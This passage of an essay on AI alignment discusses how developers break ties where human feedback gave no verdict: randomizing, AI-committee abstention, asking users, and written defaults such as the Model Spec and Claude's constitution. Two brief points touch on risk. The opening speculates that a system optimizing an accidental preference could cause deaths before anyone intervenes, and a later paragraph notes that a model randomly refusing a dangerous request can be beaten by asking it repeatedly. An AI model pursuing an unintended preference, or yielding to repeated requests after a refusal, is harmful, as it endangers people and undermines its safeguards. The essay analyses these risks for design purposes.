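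If they are right, strong optimization of an accidental preference would often fail in ways that people could easily notice, but patients could still die before anyone intervened. A planner that understood the consequences of its plans might also behave differently from one that only searches for a high score. No experiment on tie-breaking has followed a single preference through all three steps, starting where feedback gave no verdict and ending in large-scale harm.

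### Breaking ties on purpose

Developers can't avoid breaking ties, but they can decide how to do it. Leaving a trait to the base model and the random seed is also a decision, though a less visible one. Anthropic acknowledges this about Claude's personality and self-perception, writing that once it decides to create Claude, "even inaction is a kind of action". It adds that its commercial incentive might affect which traits it brings out.

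Randomizing works well when two answers are equally good and the problem comes from repetition, as with the hiking trails. The system should use a real random number generator, because language models are bad at choosing randomly. But a random choice ignores what the user cares about, even when the system could have found out. Randomizing would also be a poor way to decide whether to answer a dangerous request. If the model randomly refused half the time, someone who asked five times would have a 97% chance of getting at least one answer.

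Abstaining is safer when a wrong action would do more harm than a delay. Dale and Saad propose giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which would act only if enough members agreed. Arguments that misled some members would then usually lead to inaction, which people could correct. They admit that this doesn't suit combat or highway driving, where waiting can be as dangerous as acting. Their simplest version uses three copies of GPT-4, each fine-tuned to hold different moral views. Those copies would probably still share many leanings the fine-tuning didn't address, and a vote would not reveal them.

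Asking the user helps when they know something the model doesn't. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the first version of OpenAI's published rules for its models included asking clarifying questions when necessary as a default. When Claude is inclined to depart from what operators or users want, Anthropic prefers that it raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline rather than do something more drastic. One of Anthropic's reasons is that errors can be "duplicated across conversations". Chance errors don't cancel out when they are repeated in this way. But questions take time, and a user can't speak for everyone else an answer affects.

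Developers can also write down a default, so that people can read it and object. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a user's request to be roasted should generally override the default against abuse, but a request for help making a bomb should not override the safety rules.

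Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. Anthropic can then use written principles to settle comparisons that might otherwise have depended on a rater's habit. A default that few users change is still a skew, but somebody chose it and can revise it. Even a detailed document leaves gaps. For example, OpenAI's models all followed the company's specification but differed in whether they suggested other ways to stay safe.

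The best method depends largely on why there was no verdict.

| Why there is no verdict | A reasonable way to break the tie | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People are indifferent | Randomize | Two equally good hiking trails |
| People disagree | Ask the user, or set a default that the user can change | A short answer or a detailed one |
| The answers are incomparable | Describe the options and leave the choice to the user | Joining the Free French or staying with one's mother |
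| Nobody compared the answers | Collect comparisons if the stakes are high, and abstain until then if waiting is safe | An agent facing a kind of decision that its training never covered |
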